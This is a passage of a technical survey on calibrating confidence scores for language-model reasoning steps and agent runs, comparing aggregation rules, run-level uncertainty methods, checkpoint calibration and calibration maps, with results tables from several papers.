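| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations that a judge agreed with | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

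Only one of the three models trained on continuations alone did best with the last score. Across all eleven models, the last score was best for three, the product for four, and the minimum for four. When a larger model wrote the solutions, the last score tied for best once and was not the best in any other case.

The rules often give similar results partly because they often depend on the same step. In four of the models that Zhang and colleagues examined, more than 40% of solutions had their lowest score at the final step, so the minimum and the last score were identical. Best-of-N selection also uses only the order of the scores. If every solution had the same number of steps and its score stayed the same from step to step, all three rules would choose the same solution, even though the product would be far too low as a probability.

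Other tests have also found small differences. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last score with the product for three generators, with averages of 40.7% against 40.6%, 24.7% against 23.7%, and 42.1% for both. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper kept the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. The maximum did badly, because one good step can't make up for a mistake elsewhere. For problems with images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) found the geometric mean best or nearly best of five rules.

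Developers tend to combine step scores by the convention for their type of model. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for models trained to classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for models that give other kinds of scores. How the system uses the solution score can matter too. *SCAN* (2025) reports that weighted voting works better than picking the single highest-scoring solution, though Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from it.

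### Scores that are too high

When a system uses the result as a probability, the choice of rule matters more, and the step scores must also be calibrated. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with how often a model succeeded from each partial solution. The scores were usually too high, especially for weak models and hard problems. To correct them, the researchers retrained the scorer's final layer to predict a range of plausible success rates.

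| Model writing the solution | Problems | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Llama-3.2-1B solves only about 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a scorer that always predicted a number near zero would match the 0.004.

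Part of the overestimate probably comes from the hard labels used to train this scorer, which mark a partial solution as positive if at least one of eight attempts to complete it succeeds. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of the eight will succeed 94% of the time, so a model that learned the labels perfectly would give the partial solution a score of about 0.94. That score is reasonable as a measure of whether success is still possible, but far too high as the chance that a single attempt will succeed.

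Overestimating the chance that a solution is correct can lower accuracy when a system uses that estimate to decide how many solutions to draw. To have a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, a system needs 2 samples if each has a 90% chance of being right and 13 if each has a 30% chance. With a limit of 64, the uncorrected scores led Park and colleagues' system to draw about one sample per question. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, accuracy was then 23%, compared with 48% for always drawing 64. With corrected scores, the system reached 46% with 36% fewer samples than always drawing 64.

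The chance of success also depends on which model will finish the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

score − true chance = (score − chance for the training model) + (chance for the training model − true chance)

Suppose a strong model would succeed from a given step 80% of the time and a weaker one 50% of the time. A scorer that perfectly predicts the strong model's chances would overestimate the weaker model's by 30 percentage points. When Qiao and colleagues had a small model finish solutions that a scorer had rated, the scores were too high on average, on both familiar and new problems.

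They correct for overestimates by training several scorers and giving more weight to the lower scores. If two equally reliable scorers give 0.9 and 0.5, putting moderate extra weight on the lower score produces 0.62 instead of the average of 0.70. But if both give 0.8, the result stays at 0.8, so the method can't remove an overestimate that all the scorers share.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) addresses a flaw in the correction by Park and colleagues, which can predict a lower value for the 90th percentile of the success rate than for the 80th. The new method prevents this and generally improves calibration further, but only for scorers that already rank solutions reliably.

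### Agents that repair their errors

All the product formulas assume that a failed step can't be repaired. That may be reasonable for a proof, but agents often retry a search or fix a program after a failed test. The exact product then gives the chance of a run without errors, which differs from the chance of success.

Suppose a task needs five tool calls that each work 80% of the time. Without retries, the chance of success is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the agent notices each failure and can try once more, and the second attempt is independent of the first, each call eventually works 96% of the time and the task succeeds about 82% of the time. Multiplying the scores of every attempt would penalise the agent for failures it has already fixed.

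The effect can be larger in long runs. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of going off course at each step and, once off course, a 20% chance of getting back at each step. After 50 steps, about 91% of runs will be on course, although only 36% will have had no error.

Recovering from a bad step doesn't guarantee success, however. In ALFWorld, 201 of Qwen's 512 episodes contained a step that lengthened the remaining plan. The plan later returned to its earlier length in 60% of those episodes, but only 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agent spent undoing the damage. Their figures also imply that about 68 of the 311 episodes without such a step failed, probably because an agent can fail to make progress without ever taking a step labeled as wrong.

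*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the last, lowest and average step confidence as three measures of a run. The lowest works only if one bad step ruins the run and the agent's confidence drops when it takes that step. In ALFWorld, Qwen's average stated confidence at its first wrong step was 0.86. The last step's confidence can account for mistakes the agent has since fixed, but only if it refers to the whole task, because an agent can be certain that it sent an email even when the email gives the wrong date.

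A forecast of a run's eventual success can fall after an error and rise again after a repair, and it requires no assumption about how the steps combine. Developers need only the final outcome to check such forecasts. Lin and colleagues do this by applying a calibration metric at checkpoints during a run.

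## Scoring whole agent runs

Each label for a run-level forecast requires a whole run, and so do some of the scores. An operator can compute a run's score from the token probabilities of its steps, have the model judge its own transcript, or repeat the task and compare the results.

### What a run adds

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, describe a run as a chain of actions, observations and environment states. An action A is something the agent does, such as calling a tool or writing to the user. An observation O is what comes back, such as a search result or the user's reply. The state contains the log of the run so far and any database that the agent can change. If U stands for entropy, the uncertainty of a whole run is

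U(run) = U(task and request) + Σ [U(A_i given the state and last observation) + U(O_i given the action and state)]

Most methods keep only the action terms and combine them with a sum, a maximum or an average.

The observation terms are hard to estimate because the agent's model didn't write the observations. Oh and colleagues tried estimating them with the agent's model on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the user. The agent's model gave the user's messages very different log probabilities from those given by the model that wrote them.

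Even an exact total could be a poor predictor of failure. Suppose the agent in the bridge task asks which bridge the user means, and both replies are equally likely. The reply adds 1 bit to the total. Opening the wrong page without asking might add almost nothing, so the more careful run looks more uncertain. Oh and colleagues argue that a good method should account for the doubt that a question or search removes, which the usual sums and averages leave out.

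Agents also often have several equally good actions available. An agent might look up a booking before or after asking for the new travel dates, and if it splits its probability between the two, it looks the same as an agent that doesn't know what to do. Labels for individual steps would help researchers tell these cases apart, but only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed label every step.

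Oh and colleagues also tested simple averages on τ²-bench. The table shows each average's AUROC for predicting the outcome of a run.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
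| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Many of these results are close to chance, and the last row depends on very few failures. In telecom, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. This may be because a stuck agent repeats itself, and repeated text is easy to predict.

### Weighting the steps

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to steps where the agent seems to have gone off course. They combine the steps with a weighted root mean square:

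run uncertainty = √((1/N) × Σ (W_i × U_i)²)

U_i is the average negative log probability of the tokens in step i, including the reasoning and the action. The weight W_i depends on two distances, one between the question and the run so far, and one between the action and the observation that followed it. A small language model trained on question answering measures both distances.

Suppose the three steps of the bridge task (opening the page, writing and sending) have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. With equal weights, the combined uncertainty is 0.19. If the first step gets a weight of 3 because the page looks unrelated to the question, it rises to 0.25. But the weight might stay low, because a page about the Forth Road Bridge has most of the same words as the question.

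The more advanced version uses a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a series of measurements. It classifies each step as on course, moderately off course or far off course, and the weights depend on these states. Developers need training runs with labelled states. Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on three question-answering datasets, using Llama 3 and GPT-4o with access to search tools. They report AUROC gains of up to 20% over earlier methods.

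### Doubt inherited from earlier steps

In *UProp*, Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) split the uncertainty at each step into two parts:

uncertainty at step t = uncertainty given the earlier steps + uncertainty inherited from them

The inherited part is the mutual information between this step and the earlier ones, or how much knowing the earlier actions reduces uncertainty about this one. Suppose the agent opens the railway bridge's page half the time and the road bridge's page the other half, then copies the date it finds there. Once the page is open, the date has zero entropy. Before that, 1890 and 1964 are equally likely, so the date has 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it inherited.

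Exploring every possible run would be far too expensive. With five alternatives at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million paths. UProp samples five actions at a step, carries out one of them, and samples five more at the next step, which takes 50 samples per run. It then estimates the inherited part from the distances between the chosen action and the alternatives:

inherited uncertainty = −log Σ K(distance from the chosen action to each alternative)

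K gets smaller as the distance grows, so more varied alternatives give a higher value. The probabilities of the later action cancel out of this estimate, so it measures how varied the earlier choices were, but not whether they would have changed what happened next. For example, if an encyclopedia and a museum website both give 1890, choosing between them creates no doubt about the date, but the distance between the two actions may still be large.

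Duan and colleagues also correct for the number of steps, because the inherited parts accumulate in longer runs. If I_t is a step's own uncertainty and E_t is the inherited part, the corrected score for one sampled run is

Σ (I_t + E_t) / Σ (1 + E_t / I_t)

This equals a weighted average of the steps' own uncertainties, with weights of 1 + E_t / I_t. Suppose two steps have their own uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second also inherits 0.6. The score is 1.6/5 = 0.32, compared with 0.50 if the second step inherited nothing. Inherited uncertainty can therefore make a run look more certain, the opposite of what the method is meant to do.

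UProp still outperformed single-answer methods whose scores were combined across steps, with an AUROC 2.3% to 11% higher. The tests covered operating-system tasks and multi-step questions, with models including GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek-V3. If the experiments used the published formula, the gains came from reweighting the steps rather than from adding uncertainty inherited from earlier steps to the total.

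### Learning from the whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, train a model to combine the signals instead of choosing a formula. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), turns the token log probabilities of a finished run into 48 features in four groups:

- how confidence changes from step to step
- how much it varies within a step
- its values near the start and end of the run
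- the structure of the run, such as the number of steps and their lengths

A logistic regression then gives the probability of success as σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of features, w is the list of their learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. One version keeps all 48 features, and a reduced version sets many weights to zero. Zhang, Xiong and Wu chose a simple model because every training label requires a complete run. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, HTC had lower and more stable errors than neural networks when both were trained on 100 to 400 runs.

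The table compares the reduced version with simpler scores on SimpleQA, GPQA and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions). Each cell shows ECE followed by AUROC.

| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Average token score over the run | 0.110 / 0.692 | 0.414 / 0.649 | 0.685 / 0.551 |
| The same average, recalibrated | 0.077 / 0.691 | 0.136 / 0.643 | 0.433 / 0.570 |
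| HTC, reduced | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

On HLE, HTC nearly eliminated the calibration error but ranked runs only slightly better than stated confidence did. Much of the calibration improvement probably comes from learning that the agent usually fails on HLE. On the other two datasets, HTC improved both calibration and ranking.

A version of HTC trained on several datasets had the lowest ECE on GAIA, a set of tool-use tasks that was not in its training data. Zhang and colleagues got their success labels from a language model, which agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of the cases they checked. HTC needs log probabilities for every step, which many closed models no longer return.

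### A comparison on tool-use tasks

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared token scores, self-assessment and agreement between runs. They tested all three on the multi-step tasks from BFCL-v4, a benchmark for calling software functions, and the airline, telecom and retail tasks from τ²-bench. For every task, each of five models completed one greedy run and three runs sampled at a temperature of 0.7. They used each score to predict whether the greedy run succeeded, and the table shows how often it did.

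| Model | BFCL-v4 (200 tasks) | Airline (50) | Telecom (114) | Retail (114) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54% | 24% | 11% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5% | 52% | 25% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 20% | 11% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 49% | 74% | 61% | 55% |

Some of these groups are very small. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on only 10 BFCL tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B on 10 airline tasks. Eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. The 95% intervals for AUROC typically extended about 0.17 either side of the estimate in those combinations and 0.10 in the others, so most differences between the leading scores within a combination are uncertain.

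For the token scores, the agents wrote their actions as plain text, which made the token probabilities available for every model. Bouchard and Chauhan calculated three scores for each action: the product of the token probabilities, their geometric mean, and a confidence score based on entropy. They then turned the action scores into a score for the whole run by taking the first, last, mean or lowest value. This gave 12 scores for each of the 20 combinations, or 240 results.

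The rule used to turn step scores into a run score could reverse the result. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the product had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over the steps but 0.228 when taken from the first step alone. Of the 240 results, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that failed runs tended to score higher than successful ones. The whole interval was below 0.5 for 21 of these, 15 of which were on telecom.

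Reversing the score isn't reliable, because the direction can change between kinds of task. With GPT-4o mini, the lowest geometric mean of any step had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail and 0.24 on telecom. A developer who tested the rule on retail and then used it on telecom would have rejected many good runs.

Weighting the steps as SAUP does didn't help either. Over the 15 τ²-bench combinations, the best weighting scheme averaged an AUROC of 0.434, while the best simple rule, which used the product from the last step, averaged 0.53. The weighting schemes used only the action text and had no labelled states, so the result doesn't show how the original SAUP would have performed.

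### The model's judgement of its own transcript

For self-assessment, the model reads the tool descriptions, any company policy, and the run up to its last action. The transcript leaves out any later confirmation from the user, which could give away the answer. The model then either answers whether the task succeeded, with the probability of "True" as the score, or states a verdict and its confidence.

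Self-assessment worked well on BFCL-v4, where the probability of "True" had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models. It was much less reliable on the airline tasks, where the AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Task skill doesn't seem to explain that range, since Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both succeeded on 74% of airline tasks but had AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.66.

A likely limitation is that the model uses the same understanding to do the task and to judge it. If it misread the airline's refund policy during the run, it may well misread it again. In the bridge task, the model could catch the error when reviewing the transcript only if it noticed that the page was about a different bridge.

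### Agreement between runs

Comparing repeated runs is harder than counting matching answers. Bouchard and Chauhan tried several measures, most of which compare only action types. Suppose the greedy run in the bridge task searches, opens a page and sends an email, while a second run searches and opens a page twice before sending the email.

| Measure | What it compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
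| First action | Whether both runs start with the same type of action | 1.00 |
| Action set | Shared types divided by all types used | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Action distribution | How often each type occurs | 0.98 |
| Action sequence | Edits needed to turn one sequence into the other | 1 − 2/5 = 0.60 |

These measures ignore the details of an action. If one run opens the page on the railway bridge and the other opens the page on the road bridge, both count as "open page". A fifth measure includes the details by having a separate language model read both transcripts and decide whether they led to the same outcome. The last measure compares only the final messages, using a natural language inference model to look for contradictions.

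The next table shows each family's average AUROC. Bouchard and Chauhan took the best version in the family for each combination of model and dataset, then averaged these results.

| Family | Versions | Extra runs | Extra model calls | Average of best AUROCs | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token scores | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement of actions | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
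| Agreement of final messages | 1 | 3 | 6 small NLI checks | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Judged agreement of outcomes | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

Picking the best version after seeing the results favours families with more versions. Token scores averaged only 0.628, even with twelve versions to pick from in each combination. The gap between 0.705 for actions and 0.686 for judged outcomes might disappear if a developer had to choose one action measure in advance. On airline tasks, the best agreement measure scored higher than the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B.

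Agreement on final messages is usually weaker evidence because the last message is often the agent's report of what it did. Two runs can both end with "I've changed your booking" when one changed the wrong flight. On airline and retail, the benchmark checks the state of the database, which depends on the agent's actions rather than its message. Two successful runs might also end with different messages because the simulated users asked different follow-up questions. Final messages can still be useful when they contain the result, and for Qwen3.5-9B on airline their agreement had an AUROC of 0.83.

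Repeating the whole run also seems to provide information that resampling single actions doesn't. In a test on airline tasks with GPT-4o mini, Bouchard and Chauhan kept each transcript fixed and sampled the next action five times. The best score from these samples had an AUROC of 0.588, compared with 0.647 for judged agreement between whole runs. Both estimates are very uncertain because there were only 12 successes. A different next action may not affect the outcome, and a small early change can lead to a completely different run.

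### When most runs fail

Agreement between runs can mislead on hard tasks because agents often fail in the same way. Across the three τ²-bench domains, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 40% where both failed, and 22% where only one succeeded.

These figures show how a rare success can look suspicious. Let p be the chance that another run of the same task succeeds. The expected agreement is then

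for a successful run: 0.95p + 0.22(1 − p)

for a failed run: 0.22p + 0.40(1 − p)

If p is 0.8, a successful run agrees with 80% of the others on average and a failed run with 26%. If p is 0.11, a successful run agrees with 30% and a failed run with 38%, so the failed run looks more reliable. The two rates are equal when p is about 0.2. This simplified calculation treats all tasks as equally hard, but it fits the result for GPT-4o mini on telecom, where 11% of runs succeeded and the judged measure had an AUROC of 0.342.

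Bouchard and Chauhan also checked the judge against the database on airline and retail. Of the pairs of runs that the judge marked as having the same outcome, 88% did, and it found 93% of all the pairs that matched. The check left out pairs in which both runs failed, because the database test couldn't show whether they had failed in the same way. The judge's accuracy is therefore least certain for these pairs, which matter most on hard tasks.

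### The cost of extra runs and a simple alternative

The judge adds only about $0.002 per task, so almost all the cost of measuring agreement comes from the extra runs. A single extra run provides much of the benefit. On τ²-bench, judged agreement had an average AUROC of 0.63 with one extra run and 0.68 with three.

Repeating a run may also be impossible outside a test environment. Lin and colleagues point out that sending a message or deleting a file in one run changes the conditions for the next. To compare four runs of the bridge task, the operator would need a copy of the email system that doesn't deliver anything. Each extra run on τ²-bench also included a new conversation with the simulated user, so disagreement between runs could come from the user as well as the agent.

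Bouchard and Chauhan also report an even simpler score, the number of steps the agent took, with shorter runs rated as more likely to succeed. Averaging their τ²-bench figures gives an AUROC of about 0.66, close to the 0.68 from judging three extra runs. On telecom, the step count reached 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.40 for GPT-4o mini, because GPT-4o mini's successful runs were slightly longer.

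Length bias therefore matters for runs as well as for single responses. A new method that includes the number of steps, even indirectly, could mainly detect long runs. Bouchard and Chauhan didn't combine the step count with the other scores, so it isn't clear how much those scores add to the step count.

### Calibration at checkpoints

All the scores in that comparison need a finished run, but an operator deciding whether to stop an agent needs forecasts while it is still working. Lin and colleagues therefore had agents state their probability of eventual success at every step. They evaluated these forecasts with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It uses the ordinary ECE formula, but each case is a checkpoint, which pairs the forecast at one step with the run's final outcome.

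Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent forecasts a 60% chance of success at every step in each of 100 runs, and 70 of the runs succeed. By step 20, 50 runs have finished, all successfully, so only 20 of the remaining 50 will succeed, which is 40% rather than the forecast 60%.

| Checkpoint | Runs still going | Forecast | Eventual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
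| Step 1 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Step 20 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Both together | 150 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The TC-ECE is zero, but the agent is badly overconfident at step 20, when the operator may most need to step in. It becomes overconfident because the forecast stays the same while easy tasks finish early and difficult ones keep going.

Lin and colleagues found late overconfidence in all four of their tests. Two used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, and allowed at most six steps per run. The other two used the ALFWorld episodes from the previous section and allowed up to 50 steps per episode.

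| Agent and task | Pooled TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

A positive gap means the forecast was too high. Gemini's late gap comes from only 13 checkpoints, so its size is uncertain. In ALFWorld, the agents' confidence in their individual steps was instead too low throughout, so good calibration of the forecasts wouldn't imply good calibration of step confidence, or vice versa.

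Correcting the forecasts on pooled checkpoints doesn't solve the problem. For Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. An operator can find the problem by calculating the signed gap for each step. Reporting the ECE of the worst step is less reliable, because small groups produce large errors by chance. In a simulation of perfectly calibrated forecasts on the HotpotQA checkpoints, the worst step's error was typically 2.2 times the pooled error.

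### Comparing forecasts with the step number

Lin and colleagues also compared the agents' forecasts with a logistic regression that used only the current step number, with no information about the task or the agent's earlier actions.

| Agent and task | TC-ECE, forecast | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, forecast | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
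| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better on both measures. Successful agents tend to finish early, while failing ones continue towards the limit. The easiest type of task took 16 steps on average, with a 97% success rate, while the hardest took 46, with a 14% success rate.

For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, the differences were too small to be sure of after accounting for the number of comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the step number had an AUROC of 0.495, about chance, because nearly all the runs were short. Gemini's forecasts ranked the checkpoints better than the step number did, but their calibration was much worse.

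A fair baseline can use only what the operator knows when making a decision. On HotpotQA, adding the run's final length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but that length is unknown until the run ends. Total step counts from τ²-bench are also unknown until then, so they can help an operator decide which finished runs to review but not which active runs to stop.

As with claims and reasoning traces, a pooled AUROC doesn't measure how well a score ranks cases within a group, which here means runs at the same step. The step number is the same for all of these runs, so it can't identify which agent needs help. The agents' own forecasts might rank them better, since Llama's AUROC of 0.293 could come largely from forecasts that stay high as the remaining runs become less likely to succeed.

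## Turning scores into probabilities

A score that ranks cases well can still be far too high or too low to use as a probability. Developers correct this with a calibration map, a function that takes a raw score and returns the probability of a specific event, such as "this claim is true" or "this run will succeed". They fit the map to past cases with known outcomes, and the labels on those cases determine which event the probability describes.

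### Four common maps

Two common maps use log-odds. For a score s between 0 and 1, the log-odds are z = log(s / (1 − s)), so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes 2.94. The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

| Map | Formula or procedure | What it learns | Problem with few labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z / T) | One number, T | Fairly stable, but can't move a score across 0.5 however many labels there are |
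| Platt scaling | σ(a × z + b) | Two numbers, a and b | The slope a can become extreme if correct and incorrect cases barely overlap |
| Histogram binning | Replace each score with the accuracy in its bin | One number per bin | Small bins give noisy values and empty bins give none |
| Isotonic regression | Fit the best staircase that never goes down | The position and height of every step | Chance patterns become steps, and the ends can jump to 0 or 1 |

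In this form, all four need labels marking whether each scored case was correct. With T = 2, temperature scaling lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.81. Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −1 lowers the same score to 0.62. Developers usually choose these parameters to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the labels. When a model chooses among several options, temperature scaling divides every option's raw score by T, which leaves the top option unchanged.

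Temperature scaling fails badly when a model assigns high probabilities to answers that are usually wrong. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) fitted each method on 1,000 labelled examples. On a task about the emotional arousal in a text, the probability that DeepSeek-R1-7B gave to its answer being true had an ECE of 0.819. Platt scaling cut this to 0.007 and isotonic regression to 0.003, but temperature scaling only cut it to 0.391. The paper's other figures suggest that the model was right about 12% of the time. Temperature scaling could lower its high scores only as far as 0.5, and the resulting Brier score of 0.252 is about what a constant 0.5 would get.

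More flexible maps can do worse. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared several maps on image and document classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). For one classifier with 100 image categories, the ECE was 16.5% before calibration, 1.3% after temperature scaling, 2.7% after binning and 5.0% after isotonic regression. Matrix scaling, which replaces T with a full matrix, raised the ECE to 25.5%. It had about 10,000 parameters to learn from 5,000 images.

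### A binning example

Suppose reviewers have checked 200 claims and sorted them into five bins by raw score.

| Raw score | Claims | True claims | Binned probability | After isotonic merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

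A new claim with a raw score of 0.83 gets a probability of 0.70. The lowest bin has only ten claims, so its probability of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.15, compared with 0.03 for the top bin's 0.90.

The drop from 0.60 to 0.50 between the second and third bins could easily be chance. Isotonic regression doesn't allow the probability to fall as the score rises, so it merges the two bins and gives both 22/40 = 0.55. In practice it starts from the individual scores and, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, learns the bin edges from the data. This is risky with few labels, because if the five highest-scoring claims all happen to be true, isotonic regression gives them a probability of 1.

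### Labels for the unit being decided on

An editor who decides whether to print a paragraph needs a map from scores to probabilities that was fitted to paragraphs. Suppose 200 past paragraphs contain ten claims each, and every claim and every paragraph has a raw score of 0.99. Of the 2,000 claims, 1,900 are true, and the 100 false ones fall in 60 paragraphs.

| Label used to fit the map | Correct cases | Probability returned for 0.99 |
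|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 1,900 of 2,000 | 0.95 |
| The paragraph has no false claims | 140 of 200 | 0.70 |

Each map is accurate for its own event. But if the editor prints every paragraph that the claim map puts above 0.90, all 200 go to print and 30% contain an error. The paragraph map prevents this, though it is fitted to only a tenth as many labels.

The same problem arises between tokens and answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes next-token calibration, which is about how well a model predicts text, from semantic calibration, which is about whether its answers are right. If real texts use two wordings of the right answer equally often, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on the first word. But its answer is right either way, so 0.5 is too low as a probability that the answer is right. Dates are also a small share of all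 tokens, so the temperature that minimises the average loss per token may leave the model overconfident about dates.

A temperature fitted to tokens can therefore improve the calibration of answers, but can't guarantee it. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted one temperature to a token-level loss, drew ten responses per question and grouped them by meaning. On short questions answered from memory, the fitted temperature made the confidence in each meaning better calibrated for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

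Lamb and colleagues also tried a small network that sets a separate temperature for each token. It did worse than a single fitted temperature, and they attribute this to overfitting on words that carry little meaning. With Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage, the entropy of the response groups had an AUROC of 0.569 at the default temperature, 0.579 with separate temperatures and 0.780 with a single fitted one. They tested only short answers that are clearly right or wrong. For anything longer, a developer would still need labelled responses to check the result.

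### When calibration changes the ranking

A map is strictly increasing if a higher raw score always gives a higher probability. Temperature scaling has this property, and so does Platt scaling when a is positive. A strictly increasing map doesn't change the order of the cases, so the AUROC stays the same.

Such a map can't repair a bad aggregation rule. The earlier example compared a five-token response with a longer one containing the same doubtful token, and their geometric means were 0.77 and 0.93. A strictly increasing map might turn these into 0.50 and 0.60, but the longer response would still rank higher. The temperature in Lamb and colleagues' experiments could improve the ranking because it acted on the tokens before sampling, and so changed the responses.

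Binning and isotonic regression aren't strictly increasing. Both create ties, and binning can also reverse the order of two scores. In the table of 200 claims, binning ranks a claim scored 0.65 above one scored 0.75.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, show that a map can greatly improve calibration without improving the ranking. They fitted maps to the confidence that Qwen3-14B stated on TriviaQA. Isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.178 to 0.013 and Platt scaling cut it to 0.047, but the AUROC stayed at 0.825. On three other sets of factual questions, where the model was right 26% of the time compared with 73% on TriviaQA, the same maps left an ECE of 0.274 and 0.294.

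Rankings often carry over to a new task better than probabilities do. A probe that Xi and colleagues trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.864 on mathematics problems, but its ECE was 0.398. *TRACE* (2026) reports the same pattern for a scorer based on the record of token probabilities, and recommends using a small set of labels from the new task. With 5% of its calibration data, the scorer matched the best competing method's Brier score, although its AUROC was less stable.

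*Local Calibration* (2021) describes the four maps as global, since each makes the same correction to every case with the same score. Using a separate map for each group can change the ranking between groups. Suppose short responses with a geometric mean of 0.77 are right 85% of the time, and long ones with 0.93 are right 70% of the time. Separate maps would rank the short responses first. But if each map is strictly increasing, the order within each group stays the same. If an agent's run has a separate map for each step, two runs at step 20 share a map, so the maps can't help decide which of the two needs attention.

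Position within a response can matter as much as length. Amit and colleagues found that the ECE of the raw mean probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of a long response to above 0.5 near the end, but binned maps had high error in the opening part and much lower error afterwards. A separate map for the opening might help, but every split leaves fewer labels per map. If a developer divides 600 labelled responses by four lengths and five topics, each group has 30, and an observed accuracy of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.07. A logistic regression with length as an extra input needs less data than separate maps do because it learns from all the responses together.

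### Putting scores on one scale

A token probability of 0.60 and a stated confidence of 0.95 are not directly comparable, even though both lie between 0 and 1. If the model states 0.95 for almost every answer, that number provides little information about any particular answer. Other scores, such as entropy, can exceed 1 and rise with uncertainty instead of confidence. Averaging the raw values would give too much influence to whichever score varies most.

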